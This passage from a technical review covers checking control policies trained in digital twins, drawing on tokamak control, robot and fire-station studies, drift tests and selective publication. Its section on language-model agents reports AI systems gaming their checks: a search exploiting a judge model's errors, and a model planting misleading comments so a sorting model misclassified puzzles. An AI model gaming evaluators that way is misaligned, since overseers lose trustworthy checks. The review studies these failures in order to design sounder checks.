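Suppose that 100 possible actions would harm a machine and that the twin predicts the harm from 90 of them. During training, the policy loses reward for those 90 and stops choosing them. It may still choose the other ten, and a check in the same twin would approve them all because the twin predicts no harm from them. A second model that also detects 90% of harmful actions would catch about nine of the ten if its errors were unrelated to the twin's. If it shared half of the twin's errors, it would miss at least five.

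The hotel's heat pump, from the section on tests inside the twin, has the same problem. The half-hour burst looked efficient in the old twin, so it would pass a check against that twin every night. The old twin is still worth running to catch other problems, such as a sensor that has failed since training or a safety limit that the reward left out.

Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, trained a control policy using one model of how heat escapes from a plasma, then froze the policy and tested it with two other models, though only in simulation. During the tests, they also varied the plasma's density and the share of heating power it absorbs. They report that control remained robust. The three models were only partly independent, because they all ran inside the same program and used the same solver for the magnetic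 field.

They also added a constant error to the policy's reading of the energy stored in the plasma. The policy responded as a feedback controller should, by adjusting the machine to return the reading to its target. With a faulty sensor, though, that response pushes the true energy away from the target. A twin that relies on the same sensor would not reveal the error, so an independent check needs its own measurements as well as its own equations.

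A neural network that checks the real robot can also inherit the twin's errors if it learns from the twin's labels. Sun and colleagues trained a network to score the real robot's progress from camera images, using labels mostly from the twin. They added some labelled images from the real robot, which makes the network less dependent on the twin. On real recordings, the network scored 99.3% for recognising the main events, on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. But all 50 recordings were of successful runs, so the test gives little evidence about whether the network would notice a failure.

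### Language-model agents

A language-model agent can use a twin in a similar way. For example, an operator might ask it to prepare a cooling plant for a hot afternoon. The agent writes a plan, such as hourly settings, and the twin simulates it. If the plan breaks a limit, the agent receives the result and tries again. A plan that passes goes to the operator or directly to the plant.

Since the agent did not learn its behaviour in this twin, testing its first plan there is a more independent check than testing a policy trained in the twin would be. Each retry makes the check less independent, because the agent is now searching for a plan that passes. If the check wrongly passes 5% of bad plans and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 20 bad plans has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Limiting retries helps, and so does testing the final plan in a model that the agent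 has not used.

In the case report on floating solar panels, a language model's search exploited a physical simulator in this way. In two cases from outside engineering, collected by Dharna and colleagues, the model judging the results made errors. In the first, researchers searched automatically for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers, and a second model scored those answers. The search found prompts whose answers the second model misjudged, labelling safe ones as unsafe, so the collection filled up with useless prompts. In the second, a language model had to write varied programming puzzles. It added comments claiming that simple puzzles needed advanced skills, and the model that sorted the puzzles sorted them according to those comments. The researchers solved this by showing the sorting model only the code. A plant can take the same precaution by giving the twin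 only the settings in a plan, without the agent's explanation of why they are safe.

### Detecting a twin that no longer matches its system

A twin that was accurate during training can become wrong as the equipment wears or its surroundings change. Engineers can detect this by comparing its predictions with what happens. They must save each prediction before new measurements correct the twin, because a twin that has just been corrected always looks accurate. The comparison with real measurements is essential, since in the audit of the ANYmal simulator, alarms that relied on the simulator's own predictions did little better than guessing.

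One bad result proves little, since a good decision can have an unlucky outcome. Decisions also start from different situations, so engineers can't simply average the errors. Rhodes-Leader and Nelson (2023), in *Tracking and Detecting Systematic Errors in Digital Twins*, presented at that year's Winter Simulation Conference, offer a way round both problems:

1. After each decision, run the twin many times from the situation at that moment, with the action that was taken.
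2. Wait for the real outcome.
3. Calculate the share of simulated outcomes that are no higher than the real one.
4. Repeat for many decisions, and test whether these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

For decision j, with N simulated outcomes S and a real outcome W, the share is

Uⱼ = (number of S values ≤ Wⱼ) / N

If the twin is right, the real outcome is like one more draw from the simulated outcomes. In any situation, it should fall in the lowest tenth of them about 10% of the time and in the highest tenth equally often. If the share of simulated outcomes below the real one is usually under 0.3, real outcomes are lower than the twin predicts. If the shares cluster around 0.5, real outcomes vary less than simulated ones.

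In the main example, a city has ten fire stations with five engines each. When a major fire occupies several engines, a twin decides which two other engines to move so that as many calls as possible get a response within 15 minutes. The twin does not account for new traffic signals that delay some journeys by up to four minutes. Two standard statistical tests both detected the mismatch within 40 decisions in 92 of 100 simulated histories.

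Smaller errors take longer to find. In a separate experiment, the real average differed from the twin's by about a tenth of the overall standard deviation. The better test detected this in 12% of trials after ten decisions and in 63% after 100. It needed 10,000 simulated outcomes per decision to keep false alarms near 5%, though engineers can run these simulations later, on other computers.

The method suits policies trained in a twin because it examines the actions that were chosen, which are the ones that cause harm when a policy exploits the simulator's errors. It can't detect errors about actions that nobody takes. Rhodes-Leader and Nelson point out that their tests assumed the twin was wrong from the first decision, and that a change partway through takes considerably longer to detect. They add that an alarm can be unimportant, since a twin that is wrong by the same amount for every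 option still leads to the right choice. Engineers who repeat the test after every decision need to allow for the extra false alarms, as Dejavu does with its error budget.

The outcomes must also be independent of each other once the twin has accounted for the starting situation. Decisions in a cooling plant come five minutes apart and their effects overlap, so engineers might use only one result per day. Checking 40 decisions would then take 40 days.

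### Real-is-Sim

In *Real-is-Sim*, Abou-Chakra, Sun and colleagues (2025) put the twin between the policy and the robot. The policy observes only the simulated scene and moves only the simulated robot. The real robot copies the simulated robot's joint positions. The software compares camera images of the real objects with pictures of the simulated scene 60 times a second. Where the two differ, it applies small artificial forces that push the simulated objects towards their real positions.

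The researchers tested this on one task, pushing a T-shaped block to a marked place. The policies learned by imitating human demonstrations, so training did not reward them for exploiting the simulator. A policy trained on 30 demonstrations with the real robot succeeded about 57% of the time. The researchers then used only the simulator to find situations where the policy got stuck and to record 30 more demonstrations in those situations. Adding these raised success on the real robot to 80%, about the same as adding 30 more demonstrations with the real robot. Each success rate comes from three attempts at each of 20 starting positions.

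The researchers also tested four stages of one policy's training, both on the real robot and in the simulator. The simulator results put the four in the correct order, although the success rates could differ from those on the real robot. A simulated run counted as a success when the policy's own estimate of its progress passed 90%, so the measure of success came partly from the policy being tested.

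The approach moves the task of closing the sim-to-real gap from the policy to the twin. The researchers say this themselves, but they also write that the approach eliminates the gap, which is less accurate. When they collected demonstrations only in simulation, the simulated robot passed too close to the block and sometimes hit it when the real robot did not. The camera corrections could not undo the simulated collision, so the simulation no longer matched the real scene. The corrections also fail if the robot blocks the cameras' view of an object for long. Engineers could use the size of the artificial forces as a warning, since large forces mean that the simulator's predictions were poor.

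### What field results can establish

Only a field trial includes whatever the twin leaves out, such as steam in a bathroom or a power supply that sticks at zero. But it covers only the conditions that occurred, on one machine, and usually for a short time. The fusion results above measure the distance from a target, but they don't show whether the incumbent would have come closer. A trial can also miss rare failures. If 11 experiments pass without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence.

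Reported accuracy also depends on which part of a run is measured. The accuracy figure for the snowflake covers only the period before the plasma was lost. Subbotin and colleagues took their error statistics from the last 100 milliseconds of each controller's run to exclude the disturbance at the start. This is a fair way to measure steady control, but it omits the handover, which is one of the moments when a new controller might fail.

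Selective publication distorts the record further. Suppose 30 teams each test a policy ten times on a real robot, every policy has a true success rate of 70%, and only teams with at least nine successes publish. About four or five papers would appear, with an average success rate of 92%. Readers would overestimate the policies' success rate by 22 points, even though each team reported its runs honestly. Teams can prevent this by announcing the number of runs in advance and publishing all of them, including those in which a person or a fallback controller had to step in. Tracey and colleagues reported the controller that got worse on the real machine and the plasma they lost. Without those results, the simulator would seem to predict TCV's behavior much better than it did.
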